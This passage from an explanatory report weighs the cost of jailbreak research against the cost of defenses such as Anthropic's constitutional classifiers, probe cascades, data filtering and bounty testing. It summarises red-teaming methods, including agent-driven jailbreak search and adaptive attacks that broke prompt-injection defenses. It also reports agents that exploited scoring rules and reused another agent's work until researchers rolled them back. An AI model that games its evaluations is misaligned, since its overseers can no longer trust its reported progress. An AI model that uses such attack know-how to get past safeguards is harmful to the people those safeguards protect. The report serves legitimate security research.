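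This weakens the claim that black-box research is cheap, but it helps explain why universities can do it. A university already employs people who can do the work, and a doctoral student with a fellowship may need only a few thousand dollars more to start. The student could still spend the same half-year on another project, but a department can approve that kind of spending far more easily than the purchase of enough computing to train a frontier model.

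### Why published prices look low

Published prices mostly describe attacks that worked. A group that spends six months on an idea and finds nothing is unlikely to publish the bill, so readers see the successes without the failures that came before them. The average cost of finding one working attack is:

cost per working attack = cost of trying one idea ÷ chance that an idea works

If one idea in three works and each idea takes the budget above, a working attack costs about $196,000 on average. The published paper would still list its final run at $300. The one-in-three success rate is only an illustration, and the true rate is hard to estimate because failed projects leave few public records.

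The same selection happens within a study. Young's program sent 31,208 queries to the targets, but only 7,247 exchanges were on the conversation paths it kept. A cost estimate based on the saved conversations would have left out more than three-quarters of those queries.

The choice of target matters even more. Counting queries to all three kinds of model, Young needed about 9 queries per success on Mistral Large 3 and 314 on GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. A paper that tested the same attack only on the Mistral model would have reported about 35 times fewer queries per success than one that tested it only on GPT-OSS 20B.

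Automated searches make some of these hidden costs easier to see because the software can log every attempt, whereas few researchers keep such a complete record of their own failed attempts. Gautam and colleagues plot the number of jailbreaks against cumulative spending. On the harder targets, the plot shows a long period of spending that yielded few jailbreaks.

Published prices can also be too high for later groups, because token prices fall and public code saves them much of the labor. Selection mainly distorts estimates of the cost of discovering an attack, which is what a research group has to plan for.

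### Credits from the companies under test

OpenAI and Anthropic both give outside researchers free API credits. Anthropic usually gives $1,000 for work on AI safety and alignment topics it considers a high priority, according to its help page *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (March 2026). It reviews applications once a month and sometimes receives thousands in a week. Anthropic's credits work only on its standard public models.

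OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months, and reviews applications every three months. Researchers who need more must apply again. OpenAI's list of suitable subjects includes misuse and robustness, so attack research can qualify. The company limits the program to people at academic or other research organizations and to nonprofits that do research, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Researchers who receive credits from either company must still follow its usage policies, which could prohibit a study even if it has been funded.

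Spent only on queries, $1,000 would pay for about 71,000 of the short Opus 5.5 queries priced earlier, or for both *AutoRISE* runs eight times over. But it would cover less than half of Young's replication and only 1.5% of the worked budget.

OpenAI has a much larger offer for academics, but it covers ChatGPT and is separate from API credits. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free access for 100,000 researchers in July. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the offer lasts through 2027 and lets each researcher invite four collaborators. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reported that the program would start with 10,000 places at a limited number of universities. ChatGPT access might help a researcher write code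 or analyze results, but it does not pay for thousands of automated queries.

The main argument for credits is that they let more people test these models. OpenAI says it especially wants to support researchers with limited money and institutional backing. A few hundred dollars may determine whether a student without a grant can do a project. The company also benefits if someone finds a flaw and reports it.

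The argument against them is that the company chooses which of its critics to fund. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and then does not interfere in their work. Those researchers publish more, rise in their profession and gain influence, while others struggle for money. Nobody has to falsify a result or even feel pressure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to similar patterns in tobacco, soda and pharmaceutical research, and argue that disclosure rules in technology research are too lax.

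Their paper is about technology research in general and does not measure the effect of API credits. A grant of $1,000 also seems too small to shape many careers. Still, the credit programs have some of the features the argument describes. Anthropic picks the priority topics and does not explain rejections, so outsiders cannot tell whether it turns down projects that might embarrass it. A well-funded group can avoid this problem by paying its own API bill, but a group that depends on the credits cannot easily refuse them.

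Anthropic's rules on exemptions may affect researchers' independence more than its money does. A researcher whose work would break the usage policy can get an exemption through an Anthropic employee who is already a close collaborator, if the company approves. This favors people with connections at the company they are testing. Anthropic directs other jailbreak researchers to its bug bounty program, which pays people for finding flaws.

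### Can AI agents do the labor?

If salaries make up most of the cost, cheaper labor would reduce the budget far more than cheaper tokens. Researchers often call this testing red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) attributes the expense of manual red-teaming to the need for skilled people, extensive planning and considerable time. Several recent studies have tried to give that work to AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps by itself.

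*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) makes the boldest claim about saving time, that an agent can cut weeks of work to hours. In its case study on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, an agent completed 674 attacks and 7,727 trials in about three hours, while the human operator only described the goals and reviewed the results. However, the paper appears to be a vendor's account of its own tool, and the number of trials is weak evidence that anyone learned something new.

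*AutoRISE* gives better evidence that an agent can improve an attack. The agent was Claude Code, a programming tool, running the Claude Opus 4.6 model. In each cycle, it edited a program that generates jailbreak attempts, ran the program for five minutes, studied the grades and kept the change if the overall score rose. Gautam and colleagues tested how much the agent's programming contributed by varying how much of the program it could change. In the later cycles of a test on GPT-4.1, the success rate averaged 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program.

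The team then built two test sets of 200 prompts each from the results. On five models not used in the search, one set succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the best existing set. Newer models with strong safeguards were much harder to attack. The set that the agent developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded on 12.2% of attempts against that model and 8.5% against GPT-5.2, which the agent had not attacked during the search. The existing sets succeeded less than 2% of the time on either model.

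*Claudini* (2026) asked agents to invent attack algorithms. The agents started with 33 methods from earlier research, wrote new versions and tested them on a computing cluster. This was all white-box work on open-weight models, so the resulting methods could not be run directly against a closed model. Against an OpenAI safety filter, the best new algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests, compared with under 50% for the earlier methods. Algorithms developed on unrelated models also worked against a Meta model trained to resist hidden instructions. The best succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the strongest earlier method after automated tuning.

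The agents still needed supervision. Late in one run, Claude began to exploit the scoring rules, for example by using longer inputs than the rules allowed. This improved its score on the training example but did not help on new ones. In another run, an agent found another agent's solutions on the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers had to stop it and go back to an earlier point. Without people who could recognize these problems, the team might have reported false progress.

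Agents are also not always much cheaper than people. The penetration-testing study compared two versions of an agent that attacks computer networks, one costing $18.21 an hour and the other $59. The average professional's salary of $125,034 comes to about $60 an hour for a 40-hour week, so the more expensive version cost about as much as a person. The cheaper version found a similar number of flaws for less than a third of the money. Both agents tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best people looked further. In one case, an agent missed a more serious flaw on the same system.

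*The Attacker Moves Second* also found that people were still better than automated methods at some of this work. The study tested 12 defenses with automated attacks and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried. The paper describes people as the most effective source of attacks designed for a particular defense, but too expensive to use on a large scale.

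### Who gains from cheaper labor?

Small university groups gain the most in the short run. Gautam and colleagues needed no GPUs and spent $116 on their two main runs, which a student could pay for with a fraction of a free credit grant. An agent can test ideas overnight and write software that would otherwise take a student weeks. *Claudini* came from Imperial College London, research institutes in Tübingen, and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, so people outside the frontier laboratories already use these methods.

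But cheap skilled labor is also one of the main advantages universities have. Graduate students will spend months on an uncertain idea for much less than a company pays its engineers. If anyone can buy similar work by the token, this advantage shrinks. Three Microsoft employees wrote *AutoRISE*. A frontier laboratory can run the same kind of agent on its own models without paying list prices or waiting for a grant.

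If agents cut the researcher's half-year to two weeks and everything else stayed the same, labor would fall to about $4,800 and the total to $7,600. Queries and grading would then make up 37% of the cost instead of 4%. Agents would probably push that share higher, because they can try many more ideas and each one uses tokens. The group with the largest query budget could then search the most widely, which would favor companies.

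Universities would still have the work that agents do badly. In *Claudini*, most of the progress came from combining and tuning published methods, and the paper reports no fundamentally new algorithm. When Opus 4.6 started with one earlier method and internet access, its best error score was 2.12 (lower is better). With all 33 methods, it reached 0.12. Human researchers' ideas therefore made the agents far more effective, and a university group can contribute new ones without a large query budget. How long this will last is uncertain, because *AutoRISE* and the main *Claudini* experiments both used Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was already selling Opus 5.5 by autumn 2026.

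## What does it cost to build and test a defense?

People who call attacks cheap are usually comparing them with expensive defenses. A defense has at least four costs, which differ greatly in size. The developer may pay to retrain the protected model so that it refuses more reliably or never learns dangerous facts, to train a safeguard classifier (a separate model that screens requests and answers), and to run that classifier on every request. Someone also has to test the defense against adaptive attackers, who study how it works and change their methods to get around it.

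The developer pays for training once per version and for testing in bursts, but pays to run a classifier for as long as the service has customers. A university could afford some of these costs and would never incur others.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

One of the best-documented defenses protects Anthropic's Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this defense, which is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, defined as strategies that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. The domain was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without training would need correct answers to many questions to make such a weapon.

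The defense starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. For chemistry, the rules permit explanations of common medications and restrict advice on obtaining controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers for every category in the rules. Software then produces more samples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model also writes new attacks. Anthropic fine-tunes two classifiers on this material, one to check the user's input and one to check the main model's reply as it is written. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and the service cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

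This design avoids the cost of retraining the main model. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new samples and retrain only the classifiers. The team had also tried fine-tuning the model on successful attacks, but what it learned from ordinary text, for example, did not reliably carry over to computer code.

False alarms were a bigger problem. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. An improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and rules narrowed to chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web post accompanying the paper, 4.4% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against the unguarded model. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage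 points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, but the increase was not statistically significant. With the original, wider rules, the improved method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%.

### A cost that grows with the number of customers

The improved classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The developer pays this overhead every year:

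yearly running cost = overhead × yearly spending on inference

For a company that spends $100 million a year on inference, an overhead of 23.7% costs $23.7 million a year, while an overhead of 1% costs $1 million. If spending stays the same for five years, the totals are $118.5 million and $5 million. The cost doubles if the number of customers doubles.

The 23.7% figure is an estimate from Anthropic's list prices, which may differ from what the company pays to run its models. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged about 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The two classifiers together read all 19,930 tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as on Anthropic's current price list, the main model's work on an average exchange costs as much as about 22,360 input tokens. Classifiers that cost as much per input token as the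 main model would therefore have added about 89% to the bill. An overhead of 23.7% implies that the classifiers cost a little over a quarter as much per token, so it mattered that the team replaced the prototype's classifiers with smaller ones.

### How the overhead fell to about 1%

Further testing at Anthropic showed that attackers could get past the classifiers by scattering a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the request. This made the system harder to attack but raised its running cost by half.

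The team then cut the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one and *f* the share of traffic that reaches the expensive one, then:

average cost per request = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

In the first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore about 0.43 × *c*₂, where *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive classifier. The cheap classifier accounted for 77% of that average, so any further large saving had to come from the screening stage.

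The solution was a linear probe, a logistic regression model like the ones that Tramèr and colleagues copied. It estimates the probability of harm from the language model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for every token. The language model has already computed these, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

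With the probe, *c*₁ is close to zero and only 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, so the average cost falls to about 0.055 × *c*₂. This is roughly an eighth of the cost of the first cascade, which agrees with the saving in the paper.

Training the probe was harder than running it. The training labels show only whether a whole conversation is harmful, but the probe has to score each token, and a harmful conversation can begin exactly like a harmless one. The team therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a conversation flagged. For suspicious exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

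The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Running cost (original design = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
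| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This is consistent with the 3.5 in the table, which is a percentage of the original design's 23.7% overhead and works out to about 0.8%. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones.

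These savings depend on access to the model's activations. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it works with can build the probe.

### What does testing cost?

Anthropic tested the prototype through a private bounty program. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated over two months, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The program paid out $95,000.

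In February 2025, Anthropic opened a different test to the public for a week. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with a guarded model and spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 but paid out $55,000 in total.

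Participants in the two contests were paid a total of $150,000 for about 8,400 hours of work, or roughly $18 an hour. At the $60 an hour that a professional penetration tester earns, the same hours would have cost about $505,000. Contests are cheaper because most participants earn little or nothing. Queries were a small part of the cost, since 300,000 short exchanges would come to about $4,200 at the Opus 5.5 price used earlier. The $150,000 doesn't include pay for the employees who ran the contests and reviewed the reports.

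The staff also had to check the software that ran the tests. In the private program, a software error let participants see up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error. In the public test, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions.

Even a large contest may not show whether one defense is better than another. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version of Anthropic's system, in 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the original system's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in the same number of attempts. If each attempt is an independent trial, there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate, so the improvement could be luck. Attempts in a contest are not independent, since people learn from their failures and differ in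 skill, which makes the comparison even less certain.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many queries. If *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.005 per thousand, a tester would need about 600,000 attempts with no failures.

The choice of testers also matters. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A company that relied only on the bounty program would have overestimated the system's safety.

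### What can a university pay for?

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. In April 2024, respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing 3 out of 5 or lower. Resources varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs, while a Swiss respondent expected a national program to supply universities with thousands of Nvidia H100s, the fastest GPUs in the survey. The team recruited respondents through social media, Slack and word of mouth, so the survey gives a rough picture of academic computing in 2024, and conditions may have changed since.

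The team also measured how long it would take to train known models on such equipment. The developers of the one-billion-parameter Pythia-1B had used 64 GPUs for three days. With better settings, a machine with four A100 GPUs, costing about $85,000, could do the same job in 18 days. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 32 days on eight H100s.

A university group with this equipment could train a small safeguard classifier. Most of the survey's respondents were already using their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones. At 1.4 cents each, 100,000 synthetic exchanges would cost $1,400. However, Anthropic also used a model without safety training to write the harmful examples, and most outside groups can't get access to a closed model of that kind.

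Universities do not pay to run a classifier for millions of customers, but they lack those customers' conversations, which they would need to measure false alarms under real conditions. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds with WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and a university could do the same. Estimating a refusal rate of 0.05% to within about a fifth of its true value would take roughly 100 refusals, or about 200,000 conversations. A public dataset of this size is enough to compare classifiers, but its users may ask different questions than a new product's users would.

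Testing is harder to fit into a university budget. The 4,720 hours in Anthropic's private program equal more than two years of full-time work for one person. A student who builds a defense in a semester could not test it alone on that scale.

### Defenses that are cheap to train

Some defenses need little training. Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a small set of trainable weights to a finished model. The training aims to leave the model's activations unchanged on harmless text. On harmful text, it aims to point them in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that the model stops representing the harmful content. The original weights stay fixed, so this takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, and researchers can do it on any open-weight model that fits on their GPUs.

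A more ambitious defense is to remove dangerous text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using biology questions related to weapons but harmless in themselves. A keyword search first let through more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then discarded any of the rest that it classified as dangerous. In a stricter variant, the team discarded every document the keyword search flagged.

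The filtering classifier needed only 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as the training. For a larger model trained on the same text, the share would be lower, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. By a rough estimate, filtering took a quarter as much GPU time as training one model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 120 GPU-days. Pythia 6.9B, which has the same architecture, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the measurements by Khandelwal and colleagues imply about 470 GPU-days for the 550 billion tokens used here. The keyword search ran on ordinary processors, so the GPUs may have been idle for part of the filtering run. A group can reuse the filtered text for several models.

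The filtered models performed as well as before on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, while existing methods that modify a finished model typically fail within a few hundred steps. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this weakness, but no combination of defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information.

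The cost of the training runs still limits who can do this work. By the same estimate, eight H100s would need about 59 days to train one such model, and the team trained several. Its members came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their 80-GPU cluster was ten times the size of the largest typical allocation in the 2024 survey. If the definition of dangerous text changes, someone has to train the model again, whereas a classifier needs only new examples and another round of fine-tuning.

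### Twelve published defenses fail

A defense that is cheap to train may still be expensive to test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and every time against circuit breaking on a standard set of harmful requests.

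Some of the defenses protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads for its user. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching add text to keep the model focused on the user's request. Only about 1% of a fixed list of known attacks succeeded against them, but more than 95% succeeded once the team adapted the attacks to the defense. MetaSecAlign trains the model to ignore the hidden instructions, and adapting the attacks raised their success rate against it from 2% to 96%.

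Four of the defenses were separate detectors. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. These results do not show that Anthropic's classifiers would fail as often, because the detectors whose design is public are small models, and the automated attack received their confidence scores, which Anthropic's service does not provide. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of a defense, because detectors stop less skilled attackers.

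The original evaluations were flawed because they reused old attacks or ran automated ones not designed for the new defense. Such tests cost little, since a researcher can download a list of prompts and run it overnight. But they only show whether a defense stops attacks its designers could already have known about, and a real attacker will try something else.

Credible testing takes more work because a person has to understand each defense and choose or adapt an attack for it. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning (training a model to write better attacks), automated search and human testers. On a subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand.

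Only two of the study's 14 authors listed universities as their employers, and most of the others worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The study assumed that attackers have large amounts of computing power because it tested whether a defense could fail, not how much it would cost to break. A defense that fails 95% of the time in this study might still make some attacks too expensive for a criminal with little money, so the results do not show that the 12 defenses are worthless.

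The paper's advice to academics is cheaper to follow. It recommends that researchers spend time trying to break their own defense by hand, then publish the code and give others an easy way to attack it. Researchers often know best where their own defense is weak, and a few days spent attacking it may save months of work on an idea that fails. Public code also lets other groups help with the testing, though possibly none will.

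### Why one attack's bill is the wrong comparison

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of queries for an attack on Anthropic's classifiers at $330. That attack followed months of development and used accounts exempt from bans. Running the original classifiers on $100 million of inference would cost about 72,000 times as much. But this ratio compares the last step of one attack with a year of protection for every customer. It would also double if the company had twice as many customers, even if the attack were no easier.

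On a single query, however, an attacker who pays list price spends far more than the developer spends on screening it. If a short query costs 1.4 cents, a screening overhead of 23.7% adds about 0.33 cents, and an overhead of 1% adds 0.014 cents.

Whole projects can also be compared, starting with the earlier budget of about $65,000 for half a year of attack research. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. If each spent one month on it at the penetration tester's salary, their time would cost about $302,000. Adding the $150,000 paid out by the two earlier contests brings the total to about $452,000, or seven times the cost of the attack project. The month per author is an assumption and probably too low, and the total leaves out computing. But for the ratio to reach 72,000, the defense project would have to cost $4.7 billion.

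Whatever these prices are, defenders remain at a disadvantage because they have to stop a huge number of methods without knowing which one will come next, while an attacker needs only one that works. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. The team, led by the research organization FAR.AI, tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. Two of the leading models resisted all of them, while two others had many weaknesses. But the team does not call the two resistant models secure, because its tests cover a tiny part of the possible attacks. It recommends several independent layers of defense, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

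A defender could stop every attack by refusing every request, so the number of harmless requests a defense refuses matters as much as the number of attacks it misses. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones. If it also refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, it will block nine or ten dangerous requests a day and about 500 harmless ones. About 98% of the requests it refuses will be harmless. An attacker has no similar constraint, since a failed attempt only uses up a query and perhaps gets an account banned.

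The attacker's advantage is smaller when a harmful project requires many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a person must complete a series of steps. With an unguarded AI model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With a guarded one, they assume that the attacker gets full details 60% of the time and partial details, which work half the time, otherwise:

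chance of completing one step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing every step of a 20-step process is about 36% with the unguarded model and 0.5% with the guarded one. Sharma and colleagues present this calculation only as an illustration, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot retry any of them. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because the same method works at nearly every step.

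Research on attacks has a similar advantage over research on defenses. A university group can publish a convincing attack with a small budget, because a single reproducible success can prove that a defense has failed. A group that proposes a defense has to show that capable people tried hard to break it and could not, and even then no number of failed attacks can prove that it is secure.

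## Have stronger safeguards raised the price of an attack?

A defense that attackers can eventually break may still make a working attack more expensive to find. The price is the product of three numbers:

price of finding an attack = cost per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried

A candidate is one version of an attack that the researcher wants to test. Testing it takes several queries, because an attack that works on one harmful request may fail on the next. Suppose a query costs 1.4 cents, each candidate needs 40 queries, and one candidate in 50 works. Finding a working attack then costs $28 on average.

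Falling token prices lower the cost per query, while safeguards raise the number of queries and candidates an attack needs. In the same example, if the token price halves but only one candidate in 200 works, the price of an attack doubles to $56.

The price of a short query to OpenAI's cheapest model fell to about one-eleventh of its previous level between July and late September 2026. A safeguard on that model would have had to make attackers send about 11 times as many queries to keep their bill the same. Attackers who need a more powerful model save less, since OpenAI left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged in July.

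### A leaderboard priced in dollars

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard compares the price of an attack across companies. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same candidate attacks against flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random from the team's 67 building blocks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

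The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

Running every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team first tried each candidate on eight requests from each domain, which took 60,000. If a candidate worked on at least half of a domain's eight requests, the team tried it on 24 new ones from that domain. Only candidates that passed again were run on all 72.

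| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies the team spent about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, or $3.65 and $5.00 per candidate. One candidate in 16 worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini. The average universal jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much on Gemini, mainly because the search went through 3.5 times as many candidates for each success, while each candidate cost only 1.4 times as much.

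Each candidate received at least 40 attempts, so an attempt cost at most 9 cents on Grok and 12.5 cents on Gemini. An attempt may still have cost several times as much as a short Opus 5.5 query (1.4 cents), probably because Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning setting and wrote long answers.

The Gemini price is a rough estimate because it is based on only 18 successes in 1,000 tries. A 95% confidence interval for the number of successes runs from about 11 to 28, so the same spending would give an average cost per success of about $180 to $440.

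The red-teamer's expertise greatly reduced the number of candidates needed for a successful attack on Grok and Gemini. Of the hand-built candidates, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. The dollar figures exclude the red-teamer's time. But none of the 500 hand-built candidates worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok and Gemini, the two weaker models, the red-teamer mostly improved results in domains where random search already did well.

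Newer models are not always harder to attack. The hand-built candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains the newer model had a similar number or more, and random search found more in total.

### What would one attacker pay?

An average over 63 jailbreaks is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, who may need only one. Several of the 63 may also be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore separately estimated the cost for an attacker who tests jailbreaks one at a time and stops at the first reliable one.

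This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The survivors get a longer test of 103 requests. With that many, the attacker has only a 5% chance of accepting a candidate whose true success rate is 75%, and an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. The eight early results count toward the 103, so if a share *s* of candidates survives the first test:

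average attempts per candidate = 8 + 95*s*

If 5% survive, the average is about 13 attempts. An attacker who skipped the short test would need 103 for every candidate.

The estimate also corrects for near-duplicates. If ten working jailbreaks share most of their building blocks, they count as fewer than ten, because an attacker who misses one will probably miss the others. This correction raises the number of candidates the attacker can expect to try.

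| Domain | Grok 4.5, short test first | Grok 4.5, full test only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, short test first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

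For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every domain.

The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. That is the simple average for the domain. The one-at-a-time attacker would pay $206, or $954 without the short test. The post also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report does not support this claim, because a jailbreak had to pass in only one domain to count, and none passed in biology on Grok 4.5.

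The dollar amounts depend heavily on how certain the attacker wants to be. When the team varied this requirement, the full test took from 21 to 441 requests, and the price rose roughly in proportion. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the most expensive to attack and Grok 4.5 the cheapest at every setting, so the ranking is much more reliable than the prices.

Grading errors may partly explain the biology results. On 600 human-labeled responses, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of all biology successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The biology figure is based on only 60 real successes, and a strong jailbreak's score might fall by less if the graders missed mainly weaker successes. Still, Grok and Gemini could be easier to attack in biology than the table shows.

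This problem is less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. People checked 200 random responses from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks.

### Why $14,200 is not proof of security

The $14,200 comes from applying the rule for zero failures, described earlier, to zero successes. If 1,000 independent candidates all fail, the true share that works could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 333 candidates on average. Timm and colleagues report the cost of that search as a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on what an attacker would have to spend.

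The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of candidates work, the chance of finding one within the first 100 is about 26%.

All 12 combinations of model and domain in which no attack succeeded, including biology on Grok 4.5, have the same lower bound on cost. The bound therefore doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, or how far the cost of attacking either one exceeds it. A larger test with no successful attacks would have produced a higher bound for the same models.

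The bound also assumes that the attacker searches at random among FAR.AI's building blocks. The team left out methods that adapt to the target's responses because running them on every request would have cost too much, but these methods can be especially effective against well-protected models.

Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the method can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had developed one for cyber requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system, or its candidate jailbreaks may have missed a weakness that a skilled person could find.

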